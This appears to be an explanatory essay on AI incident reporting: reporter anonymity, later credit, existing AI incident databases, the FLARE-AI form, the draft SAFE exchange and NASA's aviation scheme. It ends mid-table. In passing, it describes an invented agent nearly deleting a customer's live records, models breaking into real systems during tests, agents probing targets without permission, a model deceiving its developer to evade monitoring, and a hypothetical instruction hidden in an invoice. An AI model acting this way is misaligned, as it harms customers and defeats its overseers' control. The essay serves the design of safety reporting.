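# AI incident reporting that protects the reporter's identity and allows later credit

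## What a reporting system must hide and what it must later prove

AI incident reporting means telling a developer, a public authority or an independent database that an AI system has caused or could cause harm. Some people who notice such problems cannot safely put their names to a report, often because they work for the company concerned or tested its product without permission. Some of them later want credit for the finding, a payment, or to hear what happened next. The same difficulty arose earlier in pilots' safety reports, tips to financial regulators and the search for software bugs, and cryptographers have worked on parts of it for decades.

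In an invented example, an engineer at an AI company reviews the logs of an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, which a customer uses on its billing records. One night the agent tries to delete the live records instead of a test copy. The command fails only because a password expired that afternoon. Her manager closes the ticket without telling the customer. The engineer describes what the log showed in a report to an independent database, leaving the name field on the web form empty. The database publishes her account, and several developers change how their agents access live data. A year later she has left the company, is applying for research posts and wants credit for the report. By then two other people also claim to have written it. The people who run the database cannot tell which of the three did, because they received only the text, which is now public.

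### Flaws, incidents and near misses

The agent's readiness to run a destructive command without checking its target is a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The policy may be unwritten, and the flaw need not have harmed anyone. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit. If an outsider could trigger the deletion by hiding an instruction in an invoice, a security researcher would call the agent's flaw a vulnerability. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have but did not. The engineer's case is a near miss because the password had expired.

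Lawmakers and database editors disagree on whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes "near harm" as well as harm. The European Union's AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", which must involve actual harm. California's SB 53 covers some events without harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The company in the invented case would probably not have to report under either law, so the engineer's account might be the only one outsiders ever get.

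*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and divides the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a condition or capability that could cause harm (the agent's carelessness). It becomes a situation once the system meets an environment where harm is possible (the customer's live records). The third stage is the near miss, and the fourth is the harm event. Most of what people could learn from a reporting system comes from the stages before the harm event. A shorter version of the paper (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. But a near miss has no victim to complain and usually no news story, so the record depends on the few people who saw it. Having so few witnesses makes it easier for a manager to work out who reported it.

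### Who knows the name

Wei and Heim, both researchers at RAND, describe any reporting system by seven choices:

- whether it aims at learning or at accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- which of the four stages it covers
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards, from sharing information to imposing penalties

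They drew these from nine American industries with established reporting, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They then went back to 30 articles on AI incident reporting, gathered in 2023 and early 2024. The most common gap was anonymity, which 21 of the 30 articles did not discuss.

Their framework has three settings for the reporter's identity. In an open system everyone who receives the report knows the name, in a confidential one only some trusted people do, and in an anonymous one only the reporter does. They treat "de-identified" as a synonym for anonymous, but the difference matters a lot here because a recipient that strips the name from a report before passing it on has still seen the name. The framework also leaves out pseudonymous reports, which are sent under a lasting name that nobody can publicly tie to a legal identity.

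| Report | Who knows the legal name | Can the recipient write back? | What a later claim could rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Everyone who sees the report | Yes | The name on it |
| Confidential | The recipient and those it trusts | Yes | The recipient's file |
| Pseudonymous | The reporter, sometimes the recipient | Yes, while the account works | Control of the account |
| Anonymous | The reporter | Only by a channel that needs no name | Something the reporter kept |

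Wei and Heim give reasons for and against making every report anonymous. They name fear of being identified and facing reprisals as a primary reason individuals stay silent. Evidence from health care supports a slightly weaker claim. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed 110 articles and counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was mentioned most often, with 161 mentions, followed by the reporting process itself, with 110. These counts measure how often researchers mention a barrier, not how many reports it prevents. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* surveyed 232 nurses who had under-reported their own exposures. When asked for their most important reason, 13.8% chose a process that was too long or complicated and 12.5% chose fear of blame, so a cumbersome process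 may prevent about as many reports as fear does.

Wei and Heim cite earlier research which found that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, a survey of cancer-care staff, 60 of 211 respondents agreed that they worried about someone tracking them down even if they gave no details.

Identification also seems to affect what people write. *Why learning opportunities from aviation incidents are lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European airline pilots and found that the confidential ones contained more about latent failures, which are weaknesses in an organisation or its equipment that go unnoticed until someone's mistake exposes them. Because pilots chose what to report, the comparison cannot show that confidentiality caused the difference. It is still relevant to whether reports are a representative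 sample of what goes wrong, a question that van der Schaaf and Kanse raise about reporting schemes in general in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*.

The case against anonymity is that nobody can question an unknown reporter. Wei and Heim warn that anonymous reports may be less reliable and may make investigation difficult or impossible. They cite *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, Barach and Small's 2000 review of reporting systems outside medicine, which credits the point to O'Leary and Chappell and does not measure how much an investigation loses. Of the 12 systems the review lists, ten were confidential and two anonymous, so experienced operators mostly preferred to know the reporter's name. Barach and Small also thought that a young system, which AI reporting still is, might need anonymity until reporters trust it and see results.

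Runciman, Merry and McCall Smith (2001) disagreed in *Improving patients' safety by gathering information*. They wrote that after many thousands of anonymous reports in Australian health care, lost follow-up was "only occasionally a problem", and that the reports held candid detail about human error that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. This is an editorial by advocates (Runciman was president of the Australian Patient Safety Foundation) and has no comparison group, but it draws on experience with a real system. Lost follow-up is also mainly a problem for one-way channels. If a reporter can reopen a mailbox with a secret code, an investigator can ask her questions without learning her name.

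Wei and Heim recommend optional anonymity for some AI incident reporting systems, depending on who reports and what the system is for. That seems right but incomplete, because their framework fixes who knows the reporter's name. It has no setting for a reporter who wants to be anonymous now and credited later.

### Credit, payment and a reply

The engineer wants credit, so she must be able to prove that she wrote the report. She needs something that the author had when she sent it and that no later reader could work out from the published text. A detailed memory of the event is not enough, because her colleagues share it. Proving authorship also doesn't establish that the account is true or that she was the first to notice the flaw.

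A reward requires more, because somebody has to receive the money and the payer usually has to check that this person is eligible. The payer may need to confirm, for example, that she did not break the programme's rules or that nobody else has already been rewarded for the same finding. Those are facts about a person, so payment tends to involve organisations that had no part in the report, such as a bank or a tax office. But a reward requires no publicity, so a reporter can take the money and remain unknown to everyone but the payer.

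To follow up on a report, its recipient needs only a way to send a message back. The recipient does not have to know who reads the message, and nobody has to prove anything to a third party. Follow-up is also the most urgent of these needs, because an investigator's questions come within days, while the engineer's wish for credit took a year to form. In the nurses' survey, 136 of the 232 wanted an anonymous or confidential option and 128 wanted feedback on the outcome, so at least 32 wanted both.

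An arrangement that meets one of these needs can fail at another. A throwaway email account would have let the database's staff question the engineer. She could also have used it to claim credit later if she still had the password and the provider had not closed the account, but it would not have shown a payer whether she was eligible. Sometimes no proof is necessary. Runciman and colleagues mention that many doctors who filed anonymously were happy to own up to their reports afterwards, at meetings with their peers. Hardly anyone would falsely claim a mistake in front of colleagues, but someone might falsely claim a discovery that helps a career.

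### Who reports, and who might find out

An insider like the engineer risks her job and her standing in a small industry, and she may have signed a confidentiality agreement that outlasts the job. She needs her identity hidden first, and credit can wait until she has left. Wei and Heim treat whistleblowing as a separate subject, so their framework covers her as an industry employee who reports an event but not as someone who accuses her employer of breaking the law, although in practice one report can do both.

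Outside researchers are in nearly the opposite position. Most want their names known, though perhaps not until the developer has fixed the flaw, because their reputation rests on published findings and some live on rewards. They fear a lawsuit or a closed account, because finding flaws can mean breaking a product's terms of use. *To Err is AI* (2024), written after a public trial of flaw reporting on an open language model, calls for a safe harbour (a promise of legal protection) for independent testers, even where a developer has no formal reporting programme. Longpre and colleagues also regard researcher liability as unresolved.

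Ordinary users seldom want credit. A user who reports that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice wants the fault fixed, and perhaps a reply, but she may have to hand over a conversation that describes the illness.

The people who might identify a reporter differ in what they can see:

- The employer knows who was on shift and who opened the log, and it may own the laptop on which the engineer typed her report.
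- The recipient sees whatever arrives with the report, such as an email address, a network address or the time of sending.
- A court can order either of them to hand over what it holds. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.
- Other reporters may have watched the same event and recognise a detail that only one colleague knew. They are also the people best placed to make a false claim of authorship.
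- The public, including journalists and later employers, has only the published text, but can compare it with everything else the suspected author has written.

Privacy researchers use the term "anonymity set" for the group of people who, as far as a given observer can tell, could have sent a message. To a reader of the database, the engineer is one of perhaps several hundred technical staff. Her manager can see that five people opened the log, so to the manager she is one of five, even if the report's name field is empty. If she was the only one who objected when the manager closed the ticket, the manager will suspect her more than the other four.

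### Where the link is kept

Leaving out the engineer's name protected her if the database leaked or a court ordered its release, but it also left no link between her and the report to support a later claim. To connect a reporter to a report a year later, someone must keep that link in the meantime. The recipient can keep it in its files, where a court or a thief may get it. A third party can hold it instead, which moves the risk to that party. The reporter can also keep it herself, but it may be found in a search of her home or lost if a disk fails. The link can also pass from one holder to another. NASA's aviation scheme, for example, returns to the pilot the strip of the form that bears his name.

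Such arrangements differ in who holds the link between the reporter and the report, how long they hold it, what the reporter keeps, and what using the link reveals and to whom.

Suppose the engineer had given her name in confidence. The database would then hold the link between her and the report for as long as it kept the file, and she would have an acknowledgement at most. To get credit, she would need the database to still exist and its staff to be willing to vouch for her. Or suppose she had stayed anonymous and the form had shown her a long random claim number, which the database stored with the report. The number would be her receipt, meaning something a reporter keeps that later proves the report was hers or lets her return to it. The database could check the number without ever having her name. But anyone who had the number could use it, including a colleague who copied it from her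 desk or a dishonest employee of the database. And if she used it to claim the report in public, her former employer would learn who wrote it when everyone else did, possibly while her confidentiality agreement was still in force.

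## How AI incident databases and flaw forms treat the reporter

The database in the engineer's story is invented. Several real ones exist, but the best known rely mainly on events that are already public, and the event in her story was not.

### The public databases

The AI Incident Database collects incidents that have appeared in the news media, and anyone can submit one. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from the public, but its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers only an event that "becomes public". The OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning reputable news outlets and has no form for public submissions. Some governments, such as the Dutch, use the OECD's common reporting framework to share information internally.

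Two other channels depend less on news coverage. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects user-submitted cases about security, ethics and performance. MITRE ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE Corporation's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, takes incident reports from anyone but concentrates on deliberate attacks. AVID would suit the engineer better because it accepts hazards and nobody attacked her agent.

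Longpre and colleagues examined all five in mid-2025, as part of the survey behind FLARE-AI, and recorded the following:

| Channel | Anonymous report allowed? | Fields required / in total | Shares reports with other organisations? | Route to publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | 7 / 19 | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | No | 9 / 10 | No | Yes |
| OECD framework (no public form) | No | 7 / 29 | Yes | Yes |
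| AVID | No | 6 / 13–19 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | 15 / 53 | Yes | No |

So she could not report her near miss anonymously to the database that fits it best. AVID's form also runs on Airtable, a commercial database service, which means a second company would handle whatever she typed.

An operator marked "no" in the survey's anonymity column might keep the reporter's name confidential or publish it beside the report. The survey did not record which, or whether the reporter receives a number, password or link for returning to the report later. For someone who wants credit in a year's time, those two facts matter about as much as whether the name field is compulsory.

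The AI Incident Database already gives a form of credit by publishing submitters' names and ranking them on a leaderboard by how much they have contributed. Sidhu and colleagues describe this as a way to encourage more submissions and so widen the database's coverage. Submissions without a name share a single entry, "Anonymous", so no one who leaves the field empty could use the public record to separate their own reports from the rest. A submitter could instead use the same pen name for each report, but to claim credit later she would have to prove that the pen name is hers.

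The leaderboard also credits whoever submits a report, who may not be the person who discovered the failure. If a journalist wrote about the billing agent and a reader sent in the article, the reader would get the credit. This is reasonable for a database of news reports, which needs volunteers to find and forward articles, but it does little for the person who first saw the failure.

### Three forms out of twelve

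Besides the five public channels, Longpre and colleagues looked at Google's form for AI vulnerabilities, Anthropic's vulnerability form, two OpenAI forms, and 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws. They also included CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which both handle ordinary software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC passes reports between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them.

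Only three of the 12 allowed a reporter to stay anonymous: the AI Incident Database, CERT/CC, and Anthropic's form, which the bounty platform HackerOne hosts. Anthropic's form covers only vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own systems. CERT/CC accepts reports about any system, but only of vulnerabilities, so the engineer would have to explain how an attacker could trigger the deletion. The AI Incident Database has the widest scope of the three, but it relies on news coverage, which is an obstacle for an event that only a handful of colleagues know about.

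Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that channels such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's existed. They were also unsure whether they could remain anonymous, whether the recipient would publish the report and who else would see it. Nine of the 12 channels did have a route to publication, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The survey found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even where the same flaw probably affects several companies' models.

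The forms also ranged in length from seven fields on OpenAI's vulnerability form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS. Long forms help the recipient reproduce and rank a flaw, but they take more of the reporter's time, and for an insider each extra detail may narrow down who could have written the report. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already disclosed the flaw publicly or planned to. Recipients considered this information critical because it shows how long they have before others learn of the flaw.

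In many places, possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the reason, and this can include images that an AI model produced during a test. A well-meaning tester who attaches such images to a report as proof may be committing an offence, even if the report is anonymous. Of the 12 channels, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters any guidance on this.

### How a FLARE-AI report is made

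Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They included 14 academics, the largest group, along with nine people from AI developers, six from incident databases, four from coordination bodies such as CERT/CC, and three from bounty platforms. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The team consulted no whistleblower organisations, which may help explain why the design suits outside testers better than employees.

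The form has eight steps. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which later questions appear. The engineer would answer "no" to the question about harm. She would then fill in a vulnerability report if she thought an attacker could exploit the flaw, or a hazard report if she didn't.

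She would then reach the page for contact details and the affected system. An early version required contact details, but the team made them optional after hearing that this was a barrier to anonymous reporting. On the page, the team still strongly encourages people to give an address and explains how it helps with follow-up. After that, she would choose the kinds of impact, describe what happened and add as much evidence as she liked. Six of the 30 possible fields are compulsory.

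The team first labelled one field of the form "policy violations". Some of the people it consulted thought that filling in the field might look like an admission of wrongdoing by the reporter, so the team changed the label to "potential policy violations". This is a small improvement, but it doesn't change the reporter's legal liability.

In FLARE-AI's last step, the reporter downloads the report as a structured file that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI does not store the report on its own server or require her to identify herself, so she can deliver the file herself by any channel she trusts. She can instead have FLARE-AI send it to developers, security agencies and databases of her choice, partly through direct connections to their software and partly by email.

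*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced a flaw-reporting system, released on 1 July 2026 as a working demonstration. The system delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the rest, it gave the reporter a file and a list of suggested recipients. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads more people, or frightened people in particular, to report.

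### What still identifies the reporter

Storing nothing removes one place where a court or a thief could look for the engineer's name, but some of FLARE-AI's features work against her.

The form preselects recipients based on the system being reported, including the system's developer. This is convenient for an outside researcher, but the engineer has to notice that her employer is on the list and remove it.

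Developers asked for a way to find the exact session in which a flaw appeared, and the form has an optional field for a session identifier, which a developer can use to retrieve the logs. A user who omits her name but fills in this field has probably revealed her account to the developer. The form also has a field for the reporter's country, which companies wanted for legal compliance. The country alone reveals little unless the company has very few employees there.

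Contact details are optional, but Longpre and colleagues list a "reporter identifier" among the core required fields of the file format. These are compatible only if the identifier can be something other than a name or an address, such as a random number. In their sample file, the author field holds an email address in plain text, which every recipient of such a file could read.

Longpre and colleagues also describe replacing reporter identifiers with one-way hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody can run it backwards to recover the text. This works well for long random identifiers but poorly for email addresses, which are easy to guess. The engineer's manager knows which five people opened the log. If he received the hashed version of her address, he could hash all five addresses and see which code matched. The usual defence is to mix in a secret value that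 the manager doesn't have, but Longpre and colleagues do not mention one.

### One report, ten recipients

Suppose the engineer sends one report to ten organisations, including her employer's competitors, CERT/CC, AVID and the AI Incident Database. This saves her a lot of work, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in a dozen separate forms could take a day or more. But ten organisations then hold copies of the report, each under its own rules.

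Longpre and colleagues write that reporters keep full control over dissemination, but a reporter loses that control once she sends the report, because she cannot recall the copies. One recipient may want to publish within a month while another is still working on a fix. Recipients may also disagree about the flaw's severity, or each assume that somebody else is talking to the customer. The design limits some of this damage by sending databases only the public information and developers the full technical detail, but it does not put anyone in charge of the case.

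For a software vulnerability, CERT/CC can take that role. It has long experience with cases that involve many companies, and Carnegie Mellon researchers have written a formal protocol, Vultron, for tracking the state of such a case across all the parties. Hazards that are not security matters have no obvious equivalent. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, recommended a central organisation to coordinate the handling of AI flaws and decide which need attention first. FLARE-AI delivers reports but is not such an organisation, and it could hardly become one while it stores nothing, because a coordinator has to keep records of its cases.

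Replies have the same problem. The technical design includes status updates from recipients to reporters, but an update can't reach the engineer if she gave no address and the system kept no record of her. If she did give an address, ten organisations could have it, and each might write to her with its own questions. A throwaway email account would hide her name from them, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

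The recipients could instead post updates on a public page under the report's identifier. The reporter could read the page without revealing her identity and learn whether anyone had fixed the flaw. She could answer questions there only if the page also accepted messages and the recipients had a way to tell hers from anyone else's.

The reporter cannot use the report's identifier to prove later that she wrote it. FLARE-AI gives each report a long random identifier but prints it inside the file, so all ten recipients have it. Ten dated copies in ten archives would be good evidence that the report existed on a certain day, but not of who wrote it, so she would still need a receipt of her own.

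Having many recipients also makes it harder to establish who reported a flaw first. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that near-identical reports, with slightly different prompts or outputs, could flood the system, and suggested using software to detect them. Merging these reports would help the recipients, but if two people found the same flaw independently, whoever merges their reports has to credit both or choose between them, and one of them may be anonymous.

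### Numbers that link reports

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for incident reports that includes numbers linking an initial report to its follow-ups and to the final report. Early reports are often incomplete because they are due before anyone understands the cause. The EU's AI Act, for instance, gives companies as little as two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Linked numbers let readers follow an event from the first report to the final explanation, and they make a database less likely to count the event more than once.

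The idea would also help an individual. The engineer could send a short account at once and add a fact a month later under the same number, without giving her name either time. But anyone can see a number in a published record, so a colleague could file a false follow-up under it. The reporter would also need a private code to show that a follow-up is hers.

Linking can also make the reporter easier to identify, because each follow-up adds details and a timestamp, and the number ties them all to one person. Five people may have seen the log in March, but perhaps only two of them also knew what the customer was told in April.

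### SAFE and its deadlines

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, formed that month and published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. The alliance had more than 120 members by then, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

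Members would have to report when an AI system enters another organisation's systems without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report an agent that goes on probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. The draft includes certain near misses, and a company could not excuse itself by pleading that it meant no harm. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the rule: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

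- 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data
- four business days to send SAFE a confidential first report
- 30 days to publish a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative reasons allow
- 90 days to report on repairs

SAFE would analyse the reports, warn affected organisations and recommend controls for recurring failures. Members would also have to preserve evidence such as prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it used.

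The confidentiality here protects the organisation that reports. Independent researchers are among the intended participants, so some individuals could take part. But neither the Linux Foundation's announcement nor the press accounts describe a way for an employee to report an event that her employer had decided to keep quiet. If the engineer's company were a member, the duty to report would fall on the company, whose manager closed the ticket. There is also no safe harbour, and Axios reports that the alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information to persuade companies to take part without one.

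SAFE was still a draft a month later. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as the alliance's current request for comments.

SAFE's backers cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots and others in aviation, as their model. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the software around an agent, which can see everything the agent does, serves as its flight recorder. This conflates two parts of aviation safety. Flight recorders capture what the aircraft did, for investigators to study after an accident, whereas NASA's system depends on people choosing to report what they saw. Logs may well be better evidence of what an agent did, but someone has to decide that the log matters. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not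 automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### A neutral recipient and the question of immunity

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations development official, argues that pilots trust NASA's reporting scheme because NASA is a public body that neither regulates them nor competes with their employers. He once filed a report after he misheard a radio message and clipped the corner of controlled airspace. Participating organisations would run SAFE, with governments admitted as "non-controlling observers", so it would have no such body at its centre. The Linux Foundation partly addresses this concern by promising neutral governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. But the governing body could still consist mostly of companies, which would do little to reassure an employee who fears her own company.

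Accascina also wants SAFE to keep reports confidential and publish the lessons, with narrow and time-limited exceptions. The organisation involved could correct errors but could not decide alone whether publication is safe. Publication would suit the engineer's purpose, since several developers improved their agents only because they could read her account. It also gives a reporter something to claim credit for later.

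In a comment on the article dated 18 August 2026, Justin Philip Flores objected that pilots file reports because they get limited immunity from penalties. He thought lawmakers and voters would be unwilling to offer AI companies the same, particularly after that summer's break-ins. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, while the public learned of the AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them, which leaves an overseer that depends on volunteered evidence with little leverage. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none existed.

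Flores is probably right about companies, and Accascina's reply doesn't really answer him, but immunity works differently for individuals. A pilot who reports his own mistake fears the regulator, which can reassure him by waiving the penalty. The engineer made no mistake, so there is no penalty to waive. She fears her manager, and a government promise of leniency toward her company would not help her. She needs a recipient outside the company that will keep her name confidential or never learn it.

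Two American policy groups, the Federation of American Scientists and Americans for Responsible Innovation, have proposed a US reporting hub whose staff alone would know who contributed a report. Staff could question the engineer about the log and, a year later, confirm to an employer that she wrote the report. But like any confidential recipient, the hub would keep a file identifying her. A court could demand that file, and her later claim to credit would depend on it.

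## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Pilots and other aviation workers who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) give their names in case the staff have questions. Once the staff have finished with a report, they send the name back to the reporter and keep no record of who filed it. From then on, only the reporter can prove having filed it.

### Why the regulator doesn't run it

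On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) recounts that the United crew told their airline, which warned its other pilots and notified the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But there was no accepted way to warn other airlines. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, recalled in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article *Secret is safe* that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

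In spring 1975 the FAA opened its own reporting programme and promised, within limits, not to punish people who used it. According to AOPA, the programme received no reports in its first six months. Pilots had some reason to be wary. According to the law-journal article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the FAA had run an earlier scheme for reporting near-collisions from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew that scheme's immunity after about a year, the number of reports fell sharply, and the FAA abandoned it.

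The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself. NASA already employed researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to punish anybody. The two agencies agreed that the FAA would pay for a new system and NASA would run it. The system opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Charles Billings, one of its founders.

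### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot climbs 400 feet above the altitude a controller gave him, notices, and descends. That evening he fills in an ASRS form. The identification strip at the top has spaces for his name, address and telephone numbers, and the type and date of the event. Below it he ticks boxes about the aircraft, weather and airspace, then describes what happened in his own words.

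NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with figures up to 2023, describes how staff handle each report. They stamp it with the date and time it arrives, and within five working days two analysts read it and decide how much more work it needs. The analysts look for accidents and crimes, which they must pass on, and for any hazard urgent enough to justify an alert to whoever can remove it, though NASA cannot order them to do so. The briefing gives an example from 2023, when Los Angeles airport responded to an alert by agreeing to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not think a piece of pavement was in use.

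If the controller has also reported the climb, staff combine the two accounts in one record. An analyst may call the pilot to clear up a point. But analysts may not check his story with anyone else, as William Reynard, then the system's director, explained in the mid-1990s in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*.

After the analysis, staff return the strip and delete the pilot's name, address and time stamp from NASA's files. They remove company names and aircraft numbers from the pilot's account, make the date and time less exact, and replace the airport's name with the code "ZZZ". A second staff member checks the record before it enters the database. NASA then destroys the paper and electronic originals.

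Anyone can search the public database, but it includes only about 7% of reports, according to AOPA. For the rest, NASA keeps broad categories without the reporter's account. Most reporters therefore have no published text to claim credit for.

Most reports now reach NASA through an airline. In a September 2025 filing with the White House budget office, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, with 107,100 (85%) coming from airlines that forward reports from their own programmes. NASA can delete the names it holds, but not the records an airline has kept. The arrangement in which only the reporter holds the link between their name and the report therefore works best for someone who writes to NASA directly.

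### The strip and the waived penalty

Becky Hooey's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021) quotes the promise on the form: "NO RECORD WILL BE KEPT OF YOUR IDENTITY." The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular with the current rules, confirms that NASA neither makes nor keeps a copy of the strip, except when a report concerns an accident or a crime. After returning the strip, NASA would have nothing to hand over if a court ordered it to name the pilot, and no copy from which to replace a lost strip. People who file online receive a verification code, according to Plane & Pilot's *True Confessions*.

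Most pilots can put the strip in a drawer and forget it. It becomes useful if the FAA learns of the climb from another source, such as the controller, and opens a case. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that he lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
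- The FAA has not found him in violation in any enforcement case during the five years before the event.
- He proves that he sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when he knew or should have known of it.

The strip is the pilot's proof that he met the last condition. The violation can still go on his record. Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report* calls this a significant sanction in itself, because a professional pilot may need a clean record to get work and insurance.

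A separate federal regulation bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case. If the evidence comes from somewhere else, the pilot may still be able to use the strip to avoid the penalty.

Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA. It leaves the reporter's name on these reports. Reynard wrote that NASA told the people concerned when it forwarded a report.

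A reporter can use the strip only to have a penalty waived. NASA doesn't pay reporters or credit them publicly. The strip would be poor evidence for a claim to credit, because it shows who filed, when, and about what kind of event, but contains none of the account. A pilot who claimed to have written a record in the public database could show only that the date and subject roughly matched. NASA gives each record a number, but states that nobody can trace the number back to the reporter. If NASA printed that number on the strip, the pilot could prove which record was his, but anyone who stole the strip could also link him to the record.

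He also loses little by using the strip, because he shows it to the FAA, which already has his name and suspects him of the violation. But claiming credit would reveal the engineer's identity to people who don't yet know it.

### What NASA gives up, and its record

Once NASA has returned the strip, it can no longer telephone the pilot. Eisenbraun gives figures from 1979 showing that analysts wanted to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those. So roughly one report in nine led to a conversation, and in about one in twenty the analyst wanted to call but couldn't reach the reporter. The FAA's circular, also titled *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979), gave 24 to 48 hours as the normal time for removing identifying details when the analyst had no questions.

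Losing contact with the reporter matters because a report's importance may emerge later. Reynard wrote that reports that look trivial alone can point to a serious problem once similar ones arrive. By then the analyst cannot ask the first pilot what they saw or tell them that their report led to a repair. NASA instead publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter, which reporters can read without identifying themselves.

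The system has still grown greatly. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists over 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alert messages by April 2026, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. NASA puts the cost of the processing contract at about $3 million a year, which works out to around $24 per aviation report.

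In its circular of 2 April 2021, the FAA stated that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. It had said the same in June 1979, after just over 17,000 reports. The FAA pays for the system, so it is not an independent source, and its records would not include a leak that nobody noticed. But the industry's advisory committee had its own security group, which inspected the system periodically, and NASA holds few names once it has returned the identification strips to reporters. The FAA's claim does not cover the airlines' programmes.

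### Immunity or confidentiality?

Eisenbraun asks whether people file reports because the FAA waives penalties or because NASA protects their names. The FAA's 1975 programme is one test, because it also offered a waiver. When NASA took over, the number of reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun (which implies that the FAA had received a few, contrary to AOPA's account). So a promise of immunity drew few reports while pilots distrusted the agency that received them. But the rise may also owe something to pilots' and controllers' organisations, which had agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database.

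In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed to abolish the waiver but keep reporters' names secret. He argued that reporters no longer needed immunity because NASA had proved it could protect their names. He said the waiver had stopped 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

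John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, disputed the damage. In about 28% of the stopped cases, he wrote, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within its own 45-day limit whether a report existed. In another 40% he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. Under pressure from Congress and the industry, Bond accepted a narrower waiver, which took effect on 1 July 1979:

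| | Before July 1979 | From July 1979 |
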